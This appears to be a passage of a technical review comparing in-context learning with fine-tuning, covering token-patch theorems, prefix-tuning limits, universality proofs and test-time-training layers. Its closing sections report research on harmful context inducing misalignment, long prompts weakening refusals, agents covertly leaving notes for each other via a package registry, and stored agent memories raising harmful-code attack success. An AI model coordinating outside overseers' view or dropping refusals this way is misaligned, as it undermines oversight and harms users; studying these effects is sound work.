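Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found two problems with the similarity scores. Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that the output without examples is a vector $z$ of length 1, and that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated vectors $r$ and $r'$, both of length $\sqrt3$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The new outputs have length 2, so after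 scaling, the two changes are

$$\frac{z+r}{2} - z = \frac{r-z}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z+r'}{2} - z = \frac{r'-z}{2}.$$

Both contain $-z$, and this alone gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average score on the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other problem was the baseline. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. They also tested a model that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and the trained normalisation. These are the averages over the five datasets in that test:

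| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the similarity is the same in the trained and untrained models, so a similarity of this size can't be a sign of learning. For attention scores, the similarity is higher in the trained model, but most of the difference comes from a single dataset.

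Deutch and colleagues also describe a structural difference between reading a prompt and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the change in a layer's output depends only on that layer and the ones below it, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning, the change in a layer's weights also depends on gradients from the layers above. They tried a version of gradient descent that removes this dependence on higher layers. Each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. Both are still low, and the researchers could not rule out side effects, such as the method's larger updates.

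### Tests on LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to using the regression results as evidence about language models. The constructions show that some transformer weights perform gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights, and the regression networks were trained only on sequences of regression examples. Shen and colleagues also ask how a fixed weight matrix could contain the factor $\eta/N$, which changes with the number of examples in the prompt.

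Their objection about sparsity is weaker. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, and LLaMA's actual matrices are much less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Rotating all the queries and keys together removes many of the zeros without changing any attention score.

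Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters when training on one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. But Shen and colleagues also tested one-at-a-time training and Adam. Over ten orderings of eight news items, LLaMA's output probabilities varied much more when the items were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them with either method.

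In their main experiment, they gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or just the value matrix of one layer, where they guessed a small simulated model might be. The prompted and fine-tuned models' ten most probable next tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

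This is good evidence that a prompt doesn't act like ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of gradient descent, since most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little in common. Shen and colleagues couldn't search every part of the network that might contain a simulated learner, and they present the equivalence as an open question.

### Any sequence of weights can be gradient descent

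The token-patch theorem of Dherin and colleagues avoids many of these objections, because it holds exactly with softmax and for any prompt. They also use it to derive a form of gradient descent. Keep the current token fixed and add the context tokens one at a time. Let $a$ be the MLP's input without context and $a_i$ its input with the first $i$ context tokens. $W_0$ is now the MLP's original first matrix, and $W_i$ is the patched matrix that replaces those $i$ tokens. The patch formula gives

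$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Dherin and colleagues write this as a gradient step with learning rate $h = 1/\|a\|^2$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\mathsf T}W),\qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a^{\mathsf T}.$$

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$, so its gradient with respect to $W$ is $\Delta_i$ for every $W$. The step therefore gives $W_i - h\Delta_i = W_{i+1}$.

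But defining the loss for a step requires $a_{i+1}$, which already determines where the step ends. The same method works for any sequence. For example, with a learning rate of 1, a step on the loss $3w$ goes from 5 to 2, and a step on $-7w$ then goes from 2 to 9. For matrices, each step uses a linear loss with gradient $\Delta_i = (W_i - W_{i+1})/h$, where $h$ is the learning rate. Dherin and colleagues concede in a remark that any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on linear losses.

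This loss, like the one in Ren and Liu's theorem, has no minimum and a constant gradient, so no step corrects an error left by an earlier one. In the regression construction, by contrast, the examples determine the squared-error loss in advance, and its gradient shrinks as the predictions improve.

As Dherin and colleagues note, the equality also holds before training. An untrained network that reads 16 solved examples has rank-one patches and "gradient steps", but it can't do the task. Because the equality holds for every network, it cannot by itself explain why some networks learn in context and others don't. These networks differ in their context vectors. Training has to shape attention so that the examples shift the MLP's input in a useful direction, and the theorem takes that shift as given.

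According to the abstract of an early version of the paper, the mechanism "may be the reason why LLMs can learn in context". The current abstract has a weaker claim, that the mechanism "may help explain" this. The weaker claim is reasonable because the theorem describes how a shift from attention affects the next layer, while a full explanation would also have to account for where useful shifts come from.

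### Replies to the triviality objection

In the current version of the paper, Dherin and colleagues also directly tested whether the updates were related to the task. They took a transformer trained for linear regression and compared its token-patches with explicit fine-tuning of the MLP on the same examples. As the number of examples grew, both reduced the test error in similar ways. The two kinds of weight change also pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity.

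The similar error curves are weak evidence, because the patched model gives the same outputs as the prompted one by construction. They show only that prompting and fine-tuning work about equally well on this task. The similar directions are better evidence, since the theorem doesn't guarantee them. However, the network was trained specifically to do regression from its prompt, and von Oswald and colleagues had already found gradient descent in that setting. Deutch and colleagues' results also show that a similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score of an untrained network.

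To compare architectures, Dherin and colleagues also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent layer of about the same size and measured how much the patch changed with each new context token. The changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed large and unstable with the recurrent layer. The researchers think this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

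A simpler explanation for the shrinking changes is that softmax attention takes an average. If attention is spread evenly, the tenth token moves the average by a tenth of the gap between its value and the previous average, and the hundredth token moves it by a hundredth of the gap. The changes would therefore shrink even in an untrained attention layer reading random text. Stable updates don't show that a network has learned anything, though they may well help it learn from its context.

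One could also reply that the token-patch is the smallest matrix that reproduces the context's effect, not an arbitrary one. But an untrained network also has such a matrix, so being the smallest doesn't connect the patch to a task.

### What models learn from the same data

Researchers can compare prompting and fine-tuning by giving a model the same information each way and testing what it can do, regardless of what happens inside the network. If reading a prompt were fine-tuning, the model should generalise similarly in both cases.

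Fine-tuning needs more examples than prompting to reach similar accuracy. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight examples, it scored 42% on sorting news by topic and 49% on SST2. With 512 examples, the scores rose to 69% and 75%, which the researchers describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that the prompted model identifies the task from the examples and then relies on what it learned earlier in training.

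Other experiments partly support this idea. Dherin and colleagues cite a finding that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones doesn't dramatically reduce performance, which would be strange if the model were learning the task from those labels. But they also cite later work in which larger models did learn from switched labels. Recognition alone is also unlikely to explain the altered arithmetic in *MatheMagic*. A prompt can probably lead to both recognition and learning, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

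Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They made up facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training data, and either put them in the context or fine-tuned the models on them. They then asked questions that required combining two statements or reversing a relation, such as inferring "Ben is Anna's student" from "Anna is Ben's teacher". Given the same facts, models generally made these inferences more flexibly from the context than after fine-tuning. However, fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

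A plausible reason is that token-patches differ from fixed weight changes. When the statement about Anna is in the context, a question about Ben can attend to it directly, and each token of the question gets its own equivalent weight change. Fine-tuning instead makes one change that improves the prediction of each word in the statement from the words before it. That objective doesn't require the change to help when the question starts from Ben. This explanation would also fit Skianis and Likas's finding that rewording the prompt hurt rank-one fine-tuning much more than it hurt prompting with examples.

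Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap. They had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, which helped the fine-tuned model generalise better. Fine-tuning can therefore provide some of the benefit of a prompt, but it helps if the model first writes out what it can infer from the prompt.

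## Which changes of behaviour a prompt can produce in a frozen model

For each token, every prompt has an equivalent weight change, but a weight change need not have an equivalent prompt. Suppose that fine-tuning has changed the first matrix of an MLP from $W$ to $W+M$. A prompt has the same effect on a token with the MLP input $a$ if it shifts that input by a vector $\delta$ with

$$W\delta = Ma .$$

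Fine-tuning can set $M$ to any matrix, but a prompt can produce $\delta$ only through attention, using trained matrices it cannot change. The same prompt also has to work for every token that follows.

### Limits in the formula

The left-hand side of the condition is always a combination of the columns of $W$. In the original transformer, $W$ maps 512 numbers to 2,048. A prompt can therefore move the layer's output in at most 512 independent directions, while fine-tuning can move it in all 2,048.

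Softmax restricts $\delta$ as well. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't lie outside the region between the values. In the running example, the current token has the value $(0, 1)$ and $a = (1, 1)$. Suppose that every other token in the vocabulary has the value $(4, 1)$ or $(0, 5)$. The attention output then lies in the triangle with these three values as corners, so $\delta$ lies in the triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. No prompt can produce $\delta = (-1, 0)$. Fine-tuning can get the same result by adding

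$$M=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

to the matrix $W$ with 1 and 2 on the diagonal. The layer then turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 2)$, which is what $W$ would have given for the input $(0, 1)$.

Repeating a token doesn't help. One copy of the token with the value $(4, 1)$ took half the attention and gave $\delta = (2, 0)$. Ignoring the effect of position, $n$ copies take $n/(n+1)$ of the attention, so nine copies give $(3.6, 0)$ and 99 copies give $(3.96, 0)$.

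Real models have several heads and many blocks, and above the first block the values themselves depend on the prompt. The patch still has a maximum size. In a pre-norm block with RMSNorm, the MLP's input has length $\sqrt d$ both with and without the context, if we count the learned scale as part of $W$. The two inputs $z_C$ and $z$ can therefore differ by at most $2\sqrt d$, and

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \frac{\|W(z_C-z)\|}{\|z\|} \le 2\,\|W\| ,$$

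where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. In the example this factor is 2, so no prompt of any length can produce a patch with a norm above 4.

This limit is loose. A context that turns $z$ into $-z$ would reverse the layer's response to the token, and much smaller weight changes can alter what a model does. A prompt may also lead to the same answer as a patch it can't reproduce. The theorem matches the output of the MLP's first layer, but Dherin and colleagues note that the rest of the network can generally turn different vectors into the same output.

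In any frozen network with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, prompts of $n$ tokens can select at most $32{,}000^n$ behaviours, because there are only that many such prompts. There are $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$ possible combinations of yes-or-no answers to 1.5 million questions, so being able to produce every combination would require some prompts of about 100,000 tokens or more, whatever the weights are. But a drastic change in behaviour can take only a few tokens to specify, as with an instruction to answer no to everything.

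### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Theorists often study inputs that are more flexible than text. A soft prompt replaces the prompt's token vectors with vectors that an optimiser can choose freely. Prefix-tuning chooses such vectors separately for every attention layer. Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a text prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

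Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that a single free vector can produce more continuations than a single token. When they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens alone, they got 24,426 different continuations. With a single free vector as the prompt, they found 46,812 in a non-exhaustive search.

They also proved that, in the first attention layer, even a prefix cannot change the relative attention a token gives to the tokens of the user's text. The score between two of those tokens depends only on their own vectors and the trained matrices. The prefix adds terms to the softmax denominator, which scales all the shares down by the same factor. In the earlier softmax example, a third token almost halved the shares of the first two, but the ratio between them stayed at about 20 to 1. Fine-tuning can reverse that ratio by changing the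 query and key matrices.

The prefix shifts the layer's output towards the prefix's value vectors. A prefix of $n$ vectors can shift the output in at most $n$ independent directions. In practice, trained prefixes used fewer, because attention was split among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions for every input.

A similar limit applies to two texts that end in the same token at the same position. In the first layer, that token has the same query in both texts, so its attention-weighted average of the prompt's values, $\bar v$, is also the same. Suppose that, without a prompt, a single head outputs $(0, 1)$ for one text and $(0, -1)$ for the other. Doubling the value matrix would change these outputs to $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. A prompt can only move both outputs towards $\bar v$. Reaching the first target requires $\bar v$ to be at $(0, 2)$ or further up, while reaching the second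 requires it to be at $(0, -2)$ or further down. No prompt can do both, however long it is. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a limit of this type for a single transformer layer with fixed weights. Tuning a soft prompt cannot memorise some datasets in which two examples share a token, although fine-tuning can.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix gave 0%. The prefix couldn't change the original model's pattern of attending to the smallest digits first.

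Prefixes did much better at selecting existing skills. Another model learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) with no indication of which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The proposed explanation is that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and the prefix shifts its output so that the MLP completes only one. Prefixes could also combine skills. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned through a prefix to sort and then add one, with 93% accuracy.

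The same model reached only 1% accuracy on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). In a four-layer version, a rank-one change to the MLP matrices reached 92% accuracy on this task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the converse. A rank-one weight change produced a behaviour that the researchers could not train a prefix to produce. In a model with several layers, this failure doesn't prove that no such prefix exists.

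### Attention in deeper layers

The limit on relative attention applies only to the layer that receives the prefix. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output for token $i$ without a prefix, $\mu$ the prefix's value, and $\alpha_i$ the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the prefix. With the prefix, the output becomes $(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\,\mu$. Leaving out the MLP, residual connections and normalisation, the second layer computes its scores from these vectors. With $H = W_q^{\mathsf T}W_k$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

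$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\mathsf T}Ht_j + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\mathsf T}Ht_j + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,t_i^{\mathsf T}H\mu + \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\mathsf T}H\mu .$$

A prefix can reverse the order of the scores. Let $H$ be the identity and $\mu = (0, 4)$. The current token's output is $(1, 0)$, and two other tokens have outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Without the prefix, the current token's scores for the other two are 1 and 0. If the current token gives half of its attention to the prefix and the other two give the prefix almost none, the current token's vector becomes $(0.5, 2)$ and the scores become 0.5 and 2.

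Petrov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is still more flexible than a prefix. Only the first term of the formula compares the two tokens, and the prefix can only scale it down. Apart from the shares, each of the middle terms depends on one token. So a prefix can make certain tokens attract more attention, but it can't give this layer a new rule for which tokens belong together. Fine-tuning can do that by changing $H$.

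It is unclear how much this restricts a network with dozens of layers. Petrov, Torr and Bibi called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the first version of their paper, but "potentially less expressive" in the published version. In the first version, they also gave an example where a prefix has no effect: an MLP with a weight matrix of zeros, which destroys all the information it receives. The patch formula gives the same result, because $W\delta$ is zero if $W$ is. They note that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a matrix.

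It is also hard to test on a large model whether prompts only select and combine existing skills, because without an independent list of the model's skills, almost any success can be explained this way afterwards. For example, you could call GPT-5's improvement on the altered arithmetic in *MatheMagic* a combination of old skills, since the model could already multiply and only had to do so in response to a plus sign. The sorting experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose everything the model had learned.

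### Networks that a prompt can program

About four months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, they constructed a single attention head that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any accuracy, given the right prefix.

The prefix works as a lookup table. Each of its $N$ vectors stores a point $p_k$ on the sphere together with the desired output $f(p_k)$ at that point. For an input $x$, the head computes

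$$\frac{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\,p_k^{\mathsf T}x)\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\,p_k^{\mathsf T}x)} .$$

This is an average of the stored outputs in which the points closest to $x$ count most, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the average favours them. For example, suppose the stored outputs on a circle are 5 at $(1, 0)$ and −3 at $(0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 10$. The input $(1, 0)$ gives almost exactly 5, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ is closer to the second point and gives −2.05. With enough points and a large enough $\lambda$, the error becomes as small as you like.

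The construction avoids the limits described above. Its weights stop the input token from attending to itself, so all the attention goes to the prefix. The prefix also supplies its values directly, so they can span whatever region the function requires. The head never has to change how it attends to the user's text, because the prefix contains all the information about the task.

But the theorem makes strong assumptions. Petrov and colleagues designed the weights by hand and allowed any vectors in the prefix. They store $\lambda$ in the length of those vectors, and less smooth functions need a larger $\lambda$. In a model that normalises token vectors before attention, an ordinary prompt couldn't store $\lambda$ this way.

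The prefix may also have to be extremely long. The theorem applies to spheres of dimension $m \ge 8$, and the prefix length that it proves sufficient grows like $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$ as the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks. For $m=8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the length by about $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. If you train the weights instead, the number of parameters typically grows like $\epsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. The researchers say their bound may be far from the best possible.

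For functions of a whole text of $T$ tokens, their construction needs $T+2$ single-head attention layers. They think training on real data is very unlikely to produce the required weights, and they leave open which functions an ordinary pretrained transformer can approximate.

Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), reconciles the two papers. A prompt can't change the learned attention over the user's text, but attention to the prompt can itself approximate any smooth function. Petrov concludes that in-context learning can be as expressive as retraining, in terms of what a model can represent.

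This conclusion is correct for some models but not all. The theorem shows that there is a network for which every function has a prompt, not that every network has this property. The sorting model is a trained network that lacks it.

### Random weights and libraries of algorithms

Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the weights do not need to be built by hand. They proved that a suitable soft prompt lets a single softmax attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in the Hölder class, a broad class of continuous functions. Each function has its own prompt, which stays the same for all inputs. They find the prompt by solving a system of linear equations so that the random layer computes a weighted average of stored outputs, much as in the lookup table above.

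The theorem shows that a network can follow a prompt without having learned anything. The task-specific information comes from whoever solves the equations, who must already know the function. The length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the network trade off against one another. The theorem assumes that the prompt's vectors can be chosen freely, so it doesn't establish what ordinary text can do to a random network.

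*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* reports that soft prompts for the simplest transformers, with one attention layer and one head, can approximate any Lipschitz sequence-to-sequence function, meaning one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. But it also reports that the number of soft tokens needed to memorise a dataset grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks.

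In other constructions, the prompt determines which algorithm the network runs, because someone designed the network to use the prompt as a program. *DeepThink* (2026) describes softmax attention models, built by Hu and colleagues, with fixed weights that approximately carry out any algorithm from a finite library, depending on the prompt. Attention must be able to implement the algorithms, and the designer must choose the class of functions, the accuracy and the maximum number of chained steps before fixing the weights. *DeepThink* also describes a construction by Liu and colleagues in which one fixed transformer simulates other transformers from a specified class, using descriptions of them encoded in its input.

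There is less theory for text prompts. Petrov and colleagues point out that a sequence of ordinary tokens can encode a soft token to any desired precision, but the network must then be able to decode it. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) lists the use of prompts to approximate discrete functions as unexplored. Petrov's thesis covers functions over token sequences, but for recurrent networks, whose weights he generates with a compiler.

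### A trained model that cannot follow every prompt

A simple example with coins shows how ordinary training restricts prompts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict coin flips, where each coin's probability of heads is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best possible predictor then only has to count. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of

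$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} .$$

Now suppose that there are only two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 20% or 80% of the time. The best predictor for this task starts at 0.5 and quickly works out which coin it has. You can try to adapt the counting model by putting flips in its prompt, which amounts to giving it a head start in its counts:

| Flips observed | Best for the two coins | Counting model, no prompt | Counting model, 3 heads and 3 tails in the prompt |
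|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Without a prompt, the model's early prediction is correct, but its later one is too confident. The prompt fixes the later prediction but makes the early one too cautious. No choice of flips makes both predictions correct, because the model has learned to count and the new task requires it to choose between two hypotheses.

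In the experiments, soft prompts consistently improved predictions on the new task but could not adapt the model optimally to the two coins. Changing the weights was more flexible because it can alter how the model updates its internal state. These results are better evidence about trained models than the universality theorems are, although predicting coin flips is a far narrower skill than predicting text. A language model has seen many kinds of task in training, so a prompt may be able to adapt it to more of them.

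### Harmful examples in the context

Petrov and colleagues drew different lessons for safety from their two papers. In the first, they argued that a prompt may be unable to give a model new harmful skills. If so, the success of adversarial prompts suggests that safety training hides such skills without removing them. In the second, they wrote that universality raises doubts about whether anyone can fully prevent a transformer from behaving badly, but that it's unclear whether this applies to real models. Settling the matter requires measurements on trained language models, because the theorems can't do it.

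Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) observed this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the context can have a similar effect on a model with frozen weights, depending on how the prompt presents them. Misaligned answers to other questions became more common when the prompt treated the harmful answers as a pattern to continue rather than material to consult. This held for fresh samples of harmful content, unseen questions and several prompt templates. The size of the effect also depended on the model, the content and where in the conversation the harmful messages appeared to come from. The finding therefore applies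 to susceptible models and doesn't show that every model will turn broadly harmful after reading harmful text.

Unlike a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning always treats the answers in its data as behaviour to continue, because it trains the model to produce them. This may be one reason why narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects while the same content in a prompt sometimes has little effect. If so, fine-tuning on harmful answers is better compared with a prompt in which those answers look like the model's own.

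Many examples in a long prompt can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

The length of the context also matters for ordinary instructions. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) notes that a prefix has less influence when the input is long relative to it, because the prefix then gets a smaller share of the attention. Suppose 9,900 tokens of conversation follow a 100-token instruction. If all the attention scores are equal, the instruction gets 1% of the attention. If each of its tokens scores 3 points higher than the others, it gets about 17%. An instruction can therefore lose influence as a conversation grows, even though its text and the weights stay the same. How much it loses depends on the scores the model has learned to give it, which differ between heads and layers, so this calculation alone doesn't predict how quickly a real model will drift from its instructions.

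In principle, the token-patch theorem covers all these cases. If a harmful context changes a model's answer, each token of the answer has exact patches that would have produced the same change. But the tests of exact patches described earlier, including those by Goldwaser and colleagues, used regression tasks and harmless requests, so they didn't examine misaligned answers. The theorem would also hold if the framing of harmful examples had made no difference, so the finding about framing isn't evidence that prompts and fine-tuning misalign a model in the same way.

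That link is an inference, but researchers could test it by computing the patches for a model's answers under both framings and comparing them with the weight change from fine-tuning on the same harmful examples. They would need patches from equally long harmless prompts as a baseline, since any two changes to the same network may look somewhat alike.

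## State that changes or persists while the weights stay fixed

A token-patch disappears with the context that produced it, because $\delta$ is zero without that context. A user who closes a conversation and opens an empty one gets the model as the developer released it.

Many systems carry information over, though. Some models contain layers that rewrite a matrix as they process text. Agents (models that act through tools over many steps) save notes and load them weeks later. Developers can also turn a prompt into a permanent weight change, the only one of these methods that alters the model file.

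### The delta rule

Softmax-free attention adds $v\,k^{\mathsf T}$ to its matrix for every token, whatever the matrix already contains. The *delta rule* adds a correction instead. Write $S$ for the matrix, $k$ and $v$ for the token's key and value, and $\beta$ for a number between 0 and 1:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $Sk$ is what the matrix currently returns for this key, and $v$ is what it should return. Take half the squared distance between them as the loss:

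$$L(S) = \tfrac12\,\|Sk - v\|^2 .$$

The gradient with respect to the output $Sk$ is $Sk - v$. As with any linear layer, the gradient with respect to the matrix is that vector times the input, $(Sk - v)\,k^{\mathsf T}$. One gradient step with learning rate $\beta$ therefore gives

$$S - \beta\,(Sk - v)\,k^{\mathsf T},$$

which is the delta rule. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, write it this way. Their model computes $\beta$ from the token itself, so the text partly sets its own learning rate.

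The two training examples from the dual form can serve as tokens, with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, values $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and $\beta = 0.5$. Starting from $S = 0$, the layer ends up with

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the same matrix as after two training steps. The values here are the raw targets, and the layer works out the errors itself. Plain softmax-free attention over the same two tokens, each multiplied by 0.5, would return $(2, 3)$ for the query $(2, 1)$ instead of $(0.5, 3)$.

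After a step, the updated matrix returns $Sk + \beta\,\|k\|^2\,(v - Sk)$ for the key it has just processed, where $S$ is the old matrix. As *OSDN* (2026) points out, the new value exactly replaces the old one if the key has length one and $\beta = 1$. In the example, $\beta\,\|k\|^2$ is also 1 for the second key, so the layer now returns $(0, 2)$ for it.

This loss has a minimum, its gradient shrinks as the error does, and the hardware actually computes the update, so the earlier objection that any sequence of matrices counts as gradient descent on suitable linear losses doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues suggest that plain softmax-free attention is worse at retrieving information from the context because its loss has a constant gradient.

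Released language models use such layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three gated delta rule layers for every softmax attention layer, and Kimi Linear replaces most softmax layers with a similar design. The gate shrinks the old matrix before each step, so older entries fade, much as they do under weight decay.

### Training while reading

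The matrix $S$ can also be replaced by a small network. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, call this a test-time-training layer. It contains a small model $f$ with weights $W$, which can be one matrix or a two-layer MLP. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on

$$\|f(k; W) - v\|^2$$

and then outputs $f(q; W)$. This inner loop runs whenever the model processes text, including after release. The outer loop is ordinary training. It adjusts the matrices that produce $k$, $v$ and $q$, and so determines what the inner loop learns.

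Sun and colleagues measured the inner loss in a network with 125 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. Each gradient step lowered the loss, and the improvement over the initial $W$ grew as the text went on, so the small model does learn from the text, at least as measured by this loss. In practice, the layer computes gradients over batches of 16 tokens because updating one token at a time is slow.

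In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained part of the main network during use. Their model is a transformer whose attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step on predicting the next token, the same task as in its original training. The step changes only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned before release. The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch.

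The researchers trained the initial weights by simulating the updates on every training text and minimising the resulting loss. In a model with three billion parameters, the method performed as well as full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length.

The updated weights did not retain exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the model with updated weights. The same model design without updates scored 7%, so the updates did not improve exact recall beyond the attention window. Unlike an exact token-patch, a few gradient steps on the context retain only what helps predict typical text.

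*ParaTTT* (2026), a recent example of work on these layers, uses multi-layer memories and describes a delta-rule version that erases outdated entries.

### Weights or hidden state

Researchers disagree about what to call the changing numbers. Sun and colleagues write that $W$ is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", because the outer loop optimises the parameters, whereas the layer produces a new $W$ for every text. A hidden state is the record that a recurrent network carries from token to token. They also count the KV cache of ordinary attention as a hidden state that grows with the text. Yang and colleagues use both "hidden state" and "fast weight" for $S$. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) uses the term "test-time memory" and distinguishes it from updates to the pretrained parameters.

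Tandon and colleagues instead say that their model compresses the context "into its weights", because they treat long texts as a continual learning problem. *Select-TTT* (2026) likewise describes test-time training as a model adapting "its parameters at inference time". But Tandon and colleagues add that one can also see their model as a recurrent network, in which case the 760-million-parameter version has a hidden state of 88 million numbers.

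Here, $S$ and $W$ are fast weights, and the weights in the saved file are frozen. This distinction is less clear in Tandon and colleagues' model, because its changing MLPs start as copies of trained weights. The saved weights stay frozen while the running copies change.

In practice, the label matters less than when the system resets the state. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the fast weights return to their learned starting values between sequences. With this reset, processing the same text from the start still gives the same result. If an operator skipped the reset, the result would also depend on earlier texts that the tester never saw.

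### Saved caches, files and notes

An ordinary transformer keeps no matrix of this kind, but the system around it can supply the same context again. When an agent loads a note from last week, the model processes the note from scratch, and each token again has a patch, even though the old patches were not stored. If the whole input is the same as before, the new patches match the old ones up to rounding.

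Saving the KV cache avoids part of this work without changing the output. Lee and colleagues describe services that process one long context and then answer many questions about it, such as a coding assistant that works in a single repository.

In a retrieval system, a search step selects which stored texts enter the context, so the same agent can retrieve different memories for different questions. Other agents read and edit their memory directly. OpenClaw, an agent platform that runs on the user's computer, stores this memory as plain text files.

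Agents can also leave notes for each other. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which agents in separate evaluation runs at OpenAI used an internal package registry as a message board, and later agents built on what earlier ones had written.

### Agents that change as their memory grows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent's own experience can weaken its safety training. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. Then, with the weights still unchanged, they put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code.

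| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its own strategies, labelled as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

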